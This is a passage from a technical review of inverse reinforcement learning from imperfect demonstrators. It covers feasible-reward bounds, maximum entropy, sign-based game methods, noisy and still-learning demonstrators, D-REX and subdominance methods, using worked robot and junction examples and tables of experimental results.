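where d\* is the optimal policy's occupancy. Under a feasible reward the mixture is within ε of the best return, and since no reward exceeds 1, moving from d to d\* changes the return by at most ‖d − d\*‖₁.

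Theorem 3.7 does not require any demonstrator to behave almost optimally. It rests on an identity that holds for any false reward r̃:

shortfall of k = shortfall of the optimal policy + r̃ · (d\* − dₖ)

The last term is the optimal policy's lead over demonstrator k. If, under r̃, the optimal policy falls short by more than δ and leads k by at least εₖ − δ, then k falls short by more than εₖ, and its bound excludes r̃. The theorem's condition ensures that such a demonstrator exists for every reward under which the optimal policy falls short by more than δ, so the gap is at most δ.

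Suppose a robot passes three junctions equally often and can turn the right or wrong way at each. The true reward is 1/3 for each right turn and 0 for each wrong one. Each of three demonstrators takes the wrong turn at a different junction, so each one's average reward per turn is 1/9 below optimal. Now consider a false reward of 1/2 for the wrong turn at junction 1, 1/4 for the right turns at junctions 2 and 3, and 0 for all other turns. The demonstrator who errs at junction 1 is optimal under this reward, so that demonstration cannot rule it out. But under the same reward, the demonstrator who errs at junction 2 loses an average of 1/6 per turn at junction 1, as the truly optimal policy does, and another 1/12 at junction 2. The total loss of 1/4 exceeds the known bound of 1/9, which rules out the false reward.

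As the learner adds the demonstrators one by one, the gap falls from 0.33 to 0.22 to 0.17, although none of them is better than the others. Theorem 3.6 guarantees only that the gap is at most 0.78, which is more than the largest possible gap. Theorem 3.7 does not help either, because its condition can't hold for a reward under which the optimal policy scores lower than every demonstrator, such as one that gives 1/3 for each wrong turn. The limits on the demonstrators' mistakes do exclude that reward, so the feasible set can give a smaller gap than either theorem guarantees.

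### Why maximum entropy fails

Multi-demonstrator maximum-entropy IRL fits one reward to everybody's behaviour instead of intersecting sets. It assumes that each demonstrator k chooses better actions more often, with a reliability βₖ > 0 fixed in advance, and finds the reward that makes all the recorded choices most likely.

Kim and colleagues' counterexample has one state and two actions, of which a₁ is better. A good demonstrator takes a₁ 90 per cent of the time, and m poor ones always take a₂. Let Δ be the learned reward of a₁ minus that of a₂. If every β is 1, the most likely Δ satisfies

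σ(Δ) = 0.9 / (1 + m)

The right-hand side is the share of all choices that were a₁. With two poor demonstrators it is 0.3, so Δ is −0.85 and the learner strongly prefers the worse action. Setting β to 5 for the good demonstrator raises the number of poor ones needed, but 11 are enough to push Δ below −0.5. For any fixed positive reliabilities, enough poor demonstrators outweigh the good one.

The good demonstrator's bound of 0.1 limits the feasible set to rewards with Δ of at least −0.11. The poor demonstrators have a bound of 1, which excludes no rewards, however many poor demonstrators there are. The set therefore still includes rewards that slightly favour a₂, and a learner that optimises one of these will always take a₂.

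### Experiments with specialists

Kim and colleagues tested their method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that lead to other squares. In one test, each demonstrator knew how to use a single portal and otherwise took the best route that ignores portals. The learner received 100 trajectories from each demonstrator and assumed a bound of 0.1 for every demonstrator. In another test, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the previous one, and the twentieth was optimal.

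| Shortfall of the optimal policy under the learned reward | 1 demonstrator | 20 demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists, feasible set | 0.389 | 0.043 |
| Specialists, maximum entropy | 0.564 | 0.550 |
| Improving demonstrators, feasible set | 0.428 | 0.002 |
| Improving demonstrators, maximum entropy | 0.594 | 0.330 |

When the demonstrators are specialists, maximum entropy gains little from the extra data, while the feasible set combines what the demonstrators know. Kim and colleagues left out the ranking-based method, which did worse than both and requires a strict ranking of demonstrators that may not exist among specialists.

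The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. A correct answer is a chain of one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote "unknown" in place of the others. The trained model was tested on whether it scored the correct answer above an answer with one wrong tool. With the feasible-set method, it did so 70.2 per cent of the time on average, and its accuracy rose from 63.7 per cent with one demonstrator to 75.2 per cent with five. Maximum entropy averaged 32.3 per cent, worse than the 50 per cent that Kim and colleagues give for a constant reward.

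Both experiments score the learned reward without training a policy on it. A weakness of the grid measure is that a constant reward would get a perfect score of 0, because it makes every policy optimal.

### What upper limits leave open

Constant rewards are always feasible, which makes many harmful rewards feasible too. Any reward r can be mixed with a constant reward so that r has weight t, where t is the smallest bound. The mixture has the same best policy as r, but each demonstrator's shortfall is t times what it was under r. Since no shortfall under r exceeds 1, every shortfall under the mixture is within its bound.

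At the three junctions, a reward of 1/4 for each wrong turn and 1/12 for each right one satisfies all three limits exactly. A robot that optimises this reward takes every wrong turn and earns no true reward, while each demonstrator earns 2/9. Under Kim and colleagues' normalisation, upper limits alone never guarantee an improvement on the best demonstrator, because if all the limits are positive, some feasible reward makes the worst policy look best, and if one of them is zero, that demonstrator is already optimal.

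The delivery robot example avoided this problem only because the learner knew the size of the reward weights. If the reversed weights were three-quarters the size, (−0.45, 0.3), B's shortfall would be 2.85 and C's would be 3.0, both within the limits. A ranking doesn't have this weakness, because shrinking a reward doesn't change the order of any two demonstrations.

Kim and colleagues recognise the problem of constant rewards and propose several remedies. One adds known performance gaps, such as "demonstrator i beats demonstrator j by at least 0.1", as further linear constraints. These constraints also rank the demonstrators they compare. Two-sided limits like those of Lazzati and colleagues can imply a ranking too. If one demonstrator falls short by at most 3.3 and another by at least 3.4, the first is better under every feasible reward.

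Another remedy is to require that, in each state s, every action no demonstrator took be worth at least a fixed margin less than v(s), the learner's value for that state. Constant rewards still satisfy this requirement if the margin is no larger than the smallest bound, because the learner can create the margin by raising v in every state. The requirement also discourages the learner from finding anything that all the demonstrators missed.

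The remedy used in the experiments selects the feasible reward under which the average demonstrator beats a poor baseline policy by the largest margin. At the junctions, with random turning as the baseline, this rule recovers the true reward exactly. Without the bounds, it could put all the reward on one junction and leave the robot indifferent at the others. But the rule still relies on a comparison, because it assumes that the demonstrators are better than the baseline. If each demonstrator took the correct turn at only one junction, they would do worse than random turning, and the rule could select a reward for wrong turns.

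Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider how to choose when no such extra information exists. Picking any feasible reward is too optimistic, and guarding against the worst one can be too cautious and hard to compute. They prefer the policy with the smallest average shortfall over a set of rewards. This is easy to optimise because return is linear in the reward, so the policy they want is the best one for the mean of those rewards. But the average depends on how the learner weights the rewards. Even equal weights on all rewards between −1 and 1 make some policies more likely to be optimal than others before the learner sees any data.

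### Where the bounds come from

A person who states that C is within 3.2 of the optimum must have some idea of what the optimum is worth, although nobody has demonstrated it. Poiani and colleagues give formulas that avoid this in special cases. If a demonstrator is optimal for the same reward but plans with a discount factor γ′ instead of γ, its shortfall is at most

2|γ − γ′| / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

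for rewards between 0 and 1. With factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound is 1.8 out of a possible 10. With 0.99 and 0.98 it is 100 out of a possible 100, which excludes nothing.

They also state that if an expert's action probabilities differ from the optimal expert's by at most ε in total in each state, the shortfall is at most ε/(1 − γ). This bound is too small, because one wrong action can have lasting effects. Suppose γ = 0.99 and an expert starts in a state that gives a reward of 1 per step, but at each step has a 1 per cent chance of taking an action that moves it permanently to a state with no reward. Then ε is 0.02 and the formula gives 2, but the expert loses about 50. Dividing by 1 − γ again gives a valid bound.

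When the bounds are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose bounds and tightening them while checking the results on validation data. The outcome can be very sensitive to the bounds chosen. In the robot example, raising B's limit from 3.4 to 3.6 admits the weights (0.18, 0.82), under which the best policy is to hit things and deliver nothing. If the learner has only C's limit and sets it at 2.7, it excludes the true weights and keeps only weights that reward collisions.

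Limits on the demonstrators' mistakes are more useful with a ranking than in place of one. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* treats both as constraints on the same unknown reward, so a learner can keep only the rewards that satisfy both. Suppose the robot's learner has the ranking of A, B and C and a crude limit of 4.0 for both B and C, with the size of the weights still fixed at 1. The limits alone allow the reversed weights, and the ranking alone guarantees a return between 3.0 and 4.0. Together they leave only weights for which the brisk corner is best, so the robot earns 4.0. If the size of the weights were unknown, the limits would add nothing, but the ranking would still guarantee at least 3.0.

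## Which other assumptions can replace a ranking?

Without a ranking or a limit on the demonstrators' mistakes, the designer may still know something about the task or the demonstrators' errors. For example, the designer may know which features are good, that the errors are random, or that the demonstrators improve with practice.

### Known signs

The robot's designer knows that deliveries are good and collisions are bad without watching any demonstrations. Syed and Schapire turn this kind of knowledge into a guarantee. They write every feature so that more of it is better, which makes collisions count negatively, and assume that the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. They then treat learning as a game. The learner picks a policy or a mixture of policies, and an opponent picks the weights that make it look worst compared with the demonstrator. The best result the learner can secure is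 the *game value*:

v\* = max over π of the min over w of w · (Φ(π) − Φ_E)

This value is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, it stays the same if the opponent chooses first. The learner could then reply with the best policy for the chosen weights, which is at least as good as the demonstrator. Syed and Schapire prove that, with enough demonstrations and computation, the learned policy's true return is at least the demonstrator's expected return plus v\*, minus a small error ε.

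The opponent puts all the weight on whichever feature has improved less, so the learner maximises the smaller of two gains, extra parcels and avoided collisions, over the average demonstration of (3, 3.67). The best point is (6, 0.67), which the robot reaches by driving carefully on two days out of three and briskly on the third. Both gains are 3, so the policy earns 3.0 more than the average demonstration for any weights with the right signs. Its true return is 3.33. It delivers more parcels and has fewer collisions than any of A, B and C, so in this case it certainly beats the best demonstration too.

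The algorithm finds such a mixture by repeatedly adjusting the weights. It starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them. It then lowers the weights most on the features where that policy is furthest ahead of the demonstrator, so the next policy has to do better on the others. It outputs an equal mixture of all the policies it found. The number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of the number of features.

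Knowing a sign is like having one more comparison. If an extra parcel is good when nothing else changes, the feature difference (1, 0) is an improvement, and if a collision is bad, so is (0, −1). The exact condition for beating the best demonstration therefore applies to signs as well as to rankings:

| Corner | Corner minus C | Knowing the ranking of A, B and C | Knowing the signs |
|---|---|---|---|
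| Brisk (8,2) | (4, −2) | Certainly better | Certainly better |
| Reckless (9,6) | (5, 2) | Certainly better | Uncertain |
| Careful (5,0) | (1, −4) | Uncertain | Certainly better |
| Parked (0,0) | (−4, −4) | Certainly worse | Uncertain |
| Hits things, delivers nothing (0,8) | (−4, 4) | Certainly worse | Certainly worse |

A learner with both the ranking and the signs can be certain that all three of the good corners beat C.

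Knowing the signs of the reward weights does not guarantee an improvement over a demonstrator who has already made a sensible trade-off. The driver who is careful on half the days and brisk on the other half averages 6.5 parcels and 1 collision, and no policy delivers more parcels without more collisions. The game value is then 0, although the optimal policy is worth 0.5 more than the driver's.

Some features also have no sign. Following distance on a motorway, for example, can be too short or too long. Syed and Schapire advise a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign to include both the feature and its negative. If the designer does this for every feature, the game value is 0 and the method only imitates. A wrong sign is worse, because the calculation does not reveal it. If the designer listed parcels as bad, parking would appear to guarantee a gain of 3 over the average demonstration,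 but it would earn 0 instead of 0.33.

In a driving simulator, Syed and Schapire's method was given demonstrations by an expert who drove slowly and tried to hit other cars and leave the road. It learned to drive at medium speed without hitting cars or leaving the road, and it did the same with no expert. The signs alone were enough in the simulator, but they are not enough for the robot, because the no-expert version maximises the worst-case return, and parking achieves the same worst-case return as careful driving. The demonstrations rule out parking because it falls short of the standard they set.

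### Random mistakes

The noisily rational demonstrator of Jeon and colleagues chooses the best action more often than any other whenever its reliability β is positive. A learner that always takes the demonstrator's most frequent action therefore avoids the demonstrator's mistakes without learning a reward.

Suppose a driver with β = 1 reaches a junction with three routes, worth 2, 1 and 0. The table also shows what happens if the driver wrongly believes that the best route is worth only 0.5, perhaps because they don't know that roadworks there ended last year.

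| Route | True value | Share of choices, random errors only | Share of choices, with the false belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 2 | 66.5% | 30.7% |
| East | 1 | 24.5% | 50.6% |
| South | 0 | 9.0% | 18.6% |
| *Driver's average* | | *1.58* | *1.12* |
| *Value of the most frequent route* | | *2* | *1* |

With random errors, the most frequent route is worth 2, and the driver's average is 1.58. With the false belief, the most frequent route is worth 1, less than the average of 1.12, because the driver's random errors sometimes lead to the better route. More recordings would only make the learner more confident in the wrong choice.

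At a single junction, the best recording already takes the best route, so the learner can only equal it. On longer tasks, the learner can do better. With 30 such junctions in a row, each unaffected by earlier choices, a perfect run earns 60 and the driver averages about 47. Almost no run avoids every mistake, so the best of 100 recordings would typically earn about 55. But 100 recordings are plenty to identify the most frequent route at each junction, and the learner earns 60 by taking those routes.

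This also requires the driver to value each action as if they would drive perfectly afterwards. A driver who knows they steer badly may sensibly avoid a narrow shortcut, and their most frequent choice would then be wrong for a robot that steers well.

The delivery robot's demonstrations A, B and C all deliver fewer parcels than the brisk policy and have more collisions. They do not look like random errors around good behaviour, so averaging them does not cancel these faults.

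Beliaev, Shih and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, extend the idea to many demonstrators of unknown skill. The learner knows who made each recording but not how good anyone is. In state s, demonstrator i follows the optimal policy with probability ρ and otherwise picks one of the |A| actions uniformly at random:

πᵢ(a | s) = ρ π\*(a | s) + (1 − ρ)/|A|

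The expertise ρ depends on both the person and the state, since someone may wash dishes well but vacuum badly. The model represents each state by the skills it needs and each person by the skills they have, and computes ρ from how well the two match. It then finds the policy and the skills that together make all the recorded actions most likely.

Estimating expertise lets the learner give more weight to skilled people. With three actions to choose from, someone with expertise ρ = 0.9 takes the best one 93 per cent of the time, and someone with ρ = 0.05 takes it 37 per cent of the time. One choice by the first person is as informative as about 23 by the second.

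Beliaev and colleagues prove that the optimal policy maximises the likelihood, but other policies may too. Suppose everyone takes three actions 70, 15 and 15 per cent of the time. They could be perfect followers of a policy that mixes the actions in those proportions, or people with ρ = 0.55 following a policy that always takes the first action. Beliaev and colleagues show that the optimal policy is the only solution if the learner knows which skills each state needs and those needs overlap enough between states. To fit the data in one state, a false policy would have to change the estimate of everyone's expertise there. Because of the overlap, this would also change the estimates in other states, where they would no longer fit the data. More demonstrators make it less likely that a false policy fits in every state.

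This ambiguity need not prevent a learned policy from beating the demonstrators. Mixing a policy with uniform noise never changes the order of its action probabilities, so both explanations of the 70–15–15 data have the same most likely action. A more serious problem is that the model assumes nobody is worse than random. In the two-action problem, a good demonstrator might choose the better action 90 per cent of the time while a poor one always chooses the worse action. If they make the same number of recordings, the most likely explanation under the model is that the poor demonstrator is a perfect expert and the good one is guessing, because the model cannot distinguish consistency from skill.

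### Demonstrators who are still learning

People often record demonstrations while they are still learning the task. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a demonstrator who acts for T steps and receives a reward after each one. The learner sees the actions but not the rewards. A *no-regret* demonstrator keeps its total regret below a bound f(T) that grows more slowly than T, so its average regret per step approaches zero as T grows. With f(T) = √T and rewards between 0 and 1, the average regret is at most 0.1 after 100 steps and 0.01 after 10,000.

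If the same choice repeats at every step, the learner can assign a reward of 1 to the demonstrator's latest action and 0 to all the others. Optimising this reward means copying the demonstrator one step late, so the learner's total loss is at most

1 + f(T)

This guarantees that the learner keeps up with the demonstrator, but not that it does better. Counting how often the demonstrator takes each action can show the learner how to improve. Suppose the best action is better than every other by at least 0.1 and f(T) = √T. The demonstrator can then take other actions at most 10√T times, which is less than half the time once T exceeds 400. After that, the most common action is the best one. Always taking it beats the demonstrator's average over the whole record, which includes the early mistakes, but doesn't beat a demonstrator who has finished learning.

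The no-regret condition does not imply that later recordings are better, so it does not justify ranking them by date. With f(T) = √T, the condition allows 100 complete failures in 10,000 steps, and the last step may be one of them.

For tasks with several states, Abdel Sadek and colleagues give a bound of |S| + f(T), where |S| is the number of states. The learner copies the demonstrator's latest action in each state, and the bound allows for one mistake per state, each losing at most 1. The bound is too low when mistakes have lasting effects. If a wrong first action traps the learner in a state with no reward, a learner that guesses before it has seen anything can lose the whole T.

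The same demonstrator may reveal almost nothing about the rest of the reward. Suppose there are two actions and the demonstrator always takes the first. The rewards may be 1 and 0, or both may be 0.5, and the demonstrator has no regret either way. Whatever the learner guesses, the straight-line distance between its guess and the true rewards averages at least 0.35 per step for one of these pairs. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove more generally that no method can bring the average error to zero for every no-regret demonstrator. The learner cannot tell from good behaviour how bad the alternatives are, as in Castro and colleagues' example of an expert who never takes the disastrous action.

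A learner can infer more from a demonstrator who keeps making mistakes at informative rates. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also consider a demonstrator who chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(β × estimated reward), with estimates that converge to the true rewards. As with a noisy judge, the learner can then infer the sizes of the reward differences from how often each option is chosen. At the junction with three routes, the logarithms of the frequencies 66.5, 24.5 and 9.0 per cent are 1 apart, which matches the differences between the true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. If the demonstrator's total estimation error grows like √T, the learner's grows like √(T log T), so the learner's average error goes to zero. A similar result holds for tasks with several states, where the learner recovers the long-run value of each action.

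These results require knowing β, and the error bound is inversely proportional to the frequency of the rarest action. With β = 5, the driver would take the southern route about once in 22,000 visits, so estimating that route's value would require a very long record.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues measure how far the action probabilities implied by the learned reward are from the true ones, and they leave two conjectures about the total of this measure over T steps unproved. For a repeated choice, they conjecture that some method keeps the total at order β√(|A|T). For several states, they conjecture β√T times a polynomial in the numbers of states and actions. A proof would also bound the loss from optimising the learned reward. For a repeated choice, their proved result already bounds that loss, since optimising a reward that is wrong by at most e loses at most 2e, but this bound is weaker than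 the conjectured one because it depends on the rarest action.

### The same goal in several environments

A learner can also find out more about a reward by watching someone pursue it in different surroundings. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, let the learner choose the environments. If it can choose any transition probabilities, it can determine the reward of every state, apart from scale and a constant, as follows:

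1. Pair up the states. In each pair, one action stays put and the other moves to the partner state. The demonstrator's choice shows which state has the higher reward. Repeat with the winners until only the best state is left, and find the worst state in the same way.
2. For every other state, let one action stay put and the other lead permanently to the worst state with probability α or the best with probability 1 − α. If the demonstrator prefers to stay, raise the gamble's chance of the best state. If not, lower it.
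3. Stop when the demonstrator is nearly indifferent. If that happens at α = 0.3, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best.

One environment can test all the states at once, so the number of environments grows only logarithmically. For 64 states and a precision of 0.01, it takes 6 environments to find the best state, 6 to find the worst and 7 to place the rest.

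A learner can rarely rearrange the world like this in practice. It may be able to move walls in a maze, but not to make a step in one corner end in another. Amin and Singh prove that choosing greedily from a limited set of environments works nearly as well as the best plan. The greedy method needs at most about 4.6n environments to guarantee removing 99 per cent of the volume of rewards that the best plan can guarantee to remove with n. They tested it on 10-by-10 mazes with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. With a single maze, even the best of the many combinations they tried was wrong by more than 5 on at least one square.

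Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ask when a given pair of environments is enough. Their experts maximise the reward plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with strength λ. Such an expert's action probabilities π(a | s) fit any reward of the form

r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

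where v can be any function of the state. One expert therefore leaves one unknown number per state. A second expert with the same reward in a different environment gives another expression for r, with its own v, and the two must agree for every state and action. With 10 states and 4 actions, this gives 40 equations in 20 unknowns. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the matrix of these equations has rank 2|S| − 1, which is 19 here. Even a shared environment can be enough if the experts discount the future differently.

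If the state includes something that no action affects, such as the weather, no number of experts is enough to determine the reward, because an expert's behaviour cannot show how much it values sunshine. This gap is harmless when the goal is to beat a demonstration, since the value of sunshine adds the same amount to every policy's return. Rolland and colleagues also give conditions under which the data lead to an optimal policy in a new environment even though they do not determine the reward.

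Both methods need optimal behaviour in every environment. Amin and Singh's learner treats each choice as an inequality the reward must satisfy, so one mistake can permanently rule out the true reward. Rolland and colleagues' learner calculates the reward from exact action probabilities, so any bias in those probabilities becomes part of the learned reward. If a demonstrator pursues the opposite of their goal everywhere, adding environments does not make this detectable, which is the same problem Armstrong and Mindermann identified.

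If the demonstrator behaves optimally, the learner can do better only in a new environment that is too hard for the demonstrator. People may be nearly optimal in simple settings and poor in complicated ones, and Amin and Singh's settings can be very simple. When the only choice is between staying in one state and moving to another, the demonstrator is comparing the two states, so assuming optimal behaviour is not much stronger than assuming a reliable judge.

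### Noise added to a copy

D-REX makes its own ranking by cloning the demonstrator and then replacing a growing share ε of the clone's actions with random ones. Brown and colleagues assume that the demonstrations are better than random behaviour and that more noise means a lower return. To justify this, they suppose that each state has one best action, which the clone picks with the same probability b in every state, and that the states visited are independent of each other. The probability of a wrong action is then (1 − b)(1 − ε) + ε(|A| − 1)/|A|. This rises with ε only if b is greater than 1/|A|, so the clone must pick the best action more often than chance. With four actions and b = 0.5, it rises from 50 per cent without noise to 75 per cent when every action is random. But more wrong actions need not mean a lower return, because a few wrong actions can matter more than all the rest. Brown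 and colleagues found that clones in most of their Atari games needed a little noise because they often got stuck without it. In Breakout, a clone might never release a new ball. A little noise can therefore raise the return, although performance fell almost steadily with noise in their tests overall. The ranking may also compare policies along only one direction in feature space, if noise moves the average feature totals along a straight line.

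### Beating every demonstration on every feature

Syed and Schapire's guarantee concerns the demonstrations' average performance, which a few bad recordings can lower. Suppose the robot's recordings are A, B and one at the brisk corner, (8,2). Their method would aim for (6.4, 0.93), which earns 3.47, far above the average of 1.4 but below the best recording's 4.0.

*Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization* (Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) compares the new behaviour with each demonstration separately. It writes all the features as costs, such as collisions and undelivered parcels. A behaviour *Pareto-dominates* a demonstration if it is no worse on any cost, which makes it at least as good under every set of non-negative weights. This holds even if the demonstrators weight the costs differently, which neither a single ranking nor a single learned reward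 allows for.

Often no behaviour dominates every demonstration, so the method minimises how far it falls short. For cost k, the *subdominance* is

max(0, αₖ × (new cost − demonstration's cost) + 1)

It is zero when the new behaviour is better by a margin of at least 1/αₖ. The method adds this up over costs and demonstrations, and chooses the α's and the reward weights to make the total small. Poor demonstrations are easy to beat by the full margin, so they contribute nothing. With A, B and the brisk recording, the lowest total is 2 for the brisk corner, 2.33 for the careful one and at least 3 for the others. The method therefore chooses the brisk corner and matches the best recording, which is already optimal. With the original A, B and C, the careful and brisk corners both dominate all three recordings, so either is certain to beat the best of them.

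There is also a guarantee for demonstrations that the learner has not seen. Call a training demonstration a support vector if the new behaviour does not beat it by more than the margin on every cost. Removing any other demonstration would leave the solution unchanged, and the solution would still dominate it. By this reasoning, which comes from the theory of support vector machines, the share of new demonstrations that the behaviour dominates is on average at least

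1 − (number of support vectors)/N

where N is the number of training demonstrations. With 15 support vectors among 100 demonstrations, it is at least 85 per cent. In a test with 20 people moving a computer cursor to a target, the method's behaviour dominated 78 per cent of new demonstrations, compared with 50 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL.

Like Syed and Schapire's method, this one needs the sign of every feature. It also needs a list that includes every important feature. A robot that dominates on parcels and collisions may still block the doorway if the list omits that. Longer lists make domination harder, because the policy must not be worse on any feature. No policy dominates both a careful recording at (5,0) and a brisk one at (8,2).

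*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) starts from the idea that people often settle for behaviour that is good enough. A behaviour is acceptable to a demonstrator if its cost, under that person's weights, is below that person's threshold. The learner is not given the weights or the threshold, but the demonstration itself is known to be acceptable. If a new behaviour has zero subdominance to the demonstration, its cost is no higher under any non-negative weights, so it is acceptable to the demonstrator too.

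Suppose B's driver will accept at most three collisions and C's driver insists on at least four parcels. The careful and brisk policies satisfy both drivers, but a policy that matches the average demonstration, with 3 parcels and 3.67 collisions, satisfies neither. Shah and colleagues point out that a guarantee about the average, such as Syed and Schapire's, does not ensure that each demonstrator finds the result acceptable.

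Their method trains the policy directly to reduce subdominance, without first learning a reward. It can also compare short stretches that start from the same state, so a recording that is poor overall can still set a high standard for the part that went well. Combining one driver's skill with lifts and another's with ramps, for example, could give the robot a higher standard than any whole recording does. A policy with zero subdominance can still be suboptimal. The careful policy is acceptable to everyone who recorded A, B and C, but it earns 3.0 out of a possible 4.0.

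## Do experiments bear the conditions out?

Every condition for improvement depends on the true reward, which the learner never observes. Researchers who work in simulators know the true reward and could measure the learned reward's largest error, the directions that the comparisons cover, and the demonstrator's shortfall. Most instead report whether the final policy beat the demonstrations, and some also report how closely the learned reward's predictions follow the true returns. According to the theorems, a policy should score well when their conditions hold, but it can also score well when they fail.

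### The D-REX results

Brown and colleagues tested D-REX in 2019 on two simulated robots, Hopper and HalfCheetah, and seven Atari games. Their demonstrators were reinforcement learning agents that had only partly learned the task. For each task, they used noisy copies of the demonstrator to generate 100 ranked trajectories, with 20 noise levels for the robots and five for the games. They then learned a reward from this ranking, trained three policies on that reward, and reported the one with the highest true return, averaged over 20 episodes.

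The table compares D-REX with two methods that use no ranking. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can no longer tell its behaviour from the demonstrator's. The constant reward is 1 at every time step, and Brown and colleagues report results for it only on the games.

| Task | Best demonstration | D-REX | GAIL | Constant reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
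| Hopper | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | 2,700.2 | – |
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 972.9 | 85.2 | – |
| Beam Rider | 2,216 | 7,220 | 1,778 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 59 | 94.7 | 0.3 | 68.9 |
| Enduro | 134 | 247.9 | 62.4 | 0 |
| Pong | 14.0 | −9.5 | −3.4 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 850 | 22,543.8 | 737.5 | 17,073.8 |
| Seaquest | 720 | 801 | 554 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 930 | 1,122.5 | 364.8 | 624 |

D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. In five of the games, even its worst episode scored higher than the best demonstration. But the table reports the best of three policies, which can't be identified without knowing the true return, so it shows what D-REX can achieve but not how often a learner would achieve it without that knowledge. The Hopper result also varies widely, with a standard deviation of 1,574 and an average only 904 above the best demonstration.

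The rankings for the games were also partly manual. Brown and colleagues added four recordings of an agent doing nothing and ranked them below all the others. Without these recordings, the learned reward function often gave a small reward for staying alive, and the agent sometimes stayed at the start screen accumulating it.

### Rewards for staying alive

The constant reward contains no information about the demonstrations, but agents trained on it beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, where surviving longer usually means scoring more. D-REX's reward for the games always lies between 0 and 1, so it also gives agents more reward for surviving longer. It must also contain something more useful, because agents trained on it outscored those trained on the constant reward in every game except Pong. The clearest evidence comes from Enduro and Seaquest, where an agent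 can survive indefinitely by doing nothing. Agents trained on the constant reward scored almost nothing in those two games, while D-REX still beat the best demonstration.

In Q\*bert, D-REX exploited a known loophole that gives almost unlimited points. In the T-REX paper, Brown and colleagues describe an agent that kept scoring by luring an enemy off the edge of the board, which no demonstration had done. That agent's learned reward predicted the returns of better trajectories poorly. If the true reward is the game's score, both policies outperformed the best demonstration, but their scores are not evidence that the learned rewards were accurate. For someone who wanted the game played as its designers intended, the score would not be the true reward.

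The Pong results fit the theory better. A Pong score cannot exceed 21, so D-REX's best demonstration was at most 7 points short of the optimum, and its policy scored well below that demonstration. T-REX had much worse demonstrations, and its policy scored −2.0 against −6 for the best of them. Neither policy played well, but even a weak policy can beat demonstrations that are far from optimal.

GAIL's result on Hopper is harder to explain, because GAIL used no rankings and still scored more than twice as much as the best demonstration. In the T-REX experiments, its average score over 25 episodes beat the best Hopper demonstration with each of three sets of demonstrations, so the result was not due to luck in choosing the best run.

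One possible explanation is that the demonstrator's errors were scattered around good behaviour. Hopper has one leg, and a fall ends the episode, so an imitator that copied the usual movement without the occasional slip would travel much further. Cloning should also smooth out such slips, yet the clone scored only 943.8, below the demonstrator's average of 1,029.1. Unlike cloning, GAIL trains in the simulator, where it can learn to recover from small deviations that are missing from the clone's training data.

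Another possible explanation is that the sign of GAIL's training reward is known. In its usual form, the reward is never negative, so when falling ends an episode, the learner can collect more reward by staying upright. This effectively builds in the information that falling is bad. HalfCheetah's episodes last for a fixed time whatever the robot does, which removes this advantage, and GAIL scored less than half as much as the best demonstration there. Brown and colleagues did not test either explanation. Training Hopper on a constant positive reward would be a simple check of the second.

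*Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) acknowledges a similar limitation. Its method combines imitation with a bonus for exploring, and it beats the demonstrators partly because the test tasks happen to reward novelty.

### Predicted and true returns

The D-REX paper's plots of predicted against true returns are its closest thing to a test of reward accuracy. They include trajectories from agents trained for longer than the demonstrator. Brown and colleagues report a fairly strong correlation on most tasks.

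But Theorem 1 requires a limit on the largest error in any state, and correlation doesn't provide one. The correlation is computed from trajectory totals, so errors in different states can cancel, and errors in states that the test trajectories never reach don't affect it. Suppose the delivery robot blocks the doorway for two minutes in every test recording, and the learned reward is right about parcels and collisions but adds 5 for each minute of blocking. It then overestimates every return by 10, which leaves the correlation perfect, but a robot that optimises this reward blocks the doorway all day.

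A bad correlation can also be harmless. Huo and colleagues measured correlations on better, unseen trajectories for D-REX and their variant, LERP. LERP divides each predicted difference in return by √(log ηᵢ − log ηⱼ), where ηᵢ and ηⱼ are the pair's noise levels, so pairs with similar noise have more influence. The returns below are averages over nine trials.

| Task | Copying: return | D-REX: return | D-REX: correlation | LERP: return | LERP: correlation |
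|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 393 | 908 | 0.79 | 1,107 | 0.90 |
| Hopper | 973 | 1,541 | −0.91 | 2,809 | −0.62 |
| Ant | 697 | 395 | 0.95 | 613 | 0.96 |
| Walker2d | 233 | 1,494 | −0.07 | 1,826 | −0.12 |
| Humanoid | 201 | 437 | 0.88 | 634 | 0.96 |

On Ant, both rewards predicted the returns of better trajectories almost perfectly, but the policies trained on them did worse than simple copying. On Hopper, both rewards tended to rank the better trajectories in the wrong order, yet the policies trained on them did far better than copying.

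The delivery robot example shows how the Hopper result is possible. Suppose the unseen trajectories are (8,2), (8.5,4) and (9,6), with true returns of 4.0, 3.5 and 3.0. A reward that counts only parcels ranks them backwards, for a correlation of −1. Optimising it still gives a policy with a true return of 3.0, compared with 0.8 for the best demonstration, because the reward correctly ranks all three trajectories above the demonstrations.

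Huo and colleagues tested LERP on 12 tasks, including seven Atari games, and report that it beat the best demonstration on nine. They acknowledge that they did not investigate how poor the demonstrations must be for their method to have an advantage, so the shortfall in their theorem remains untested.

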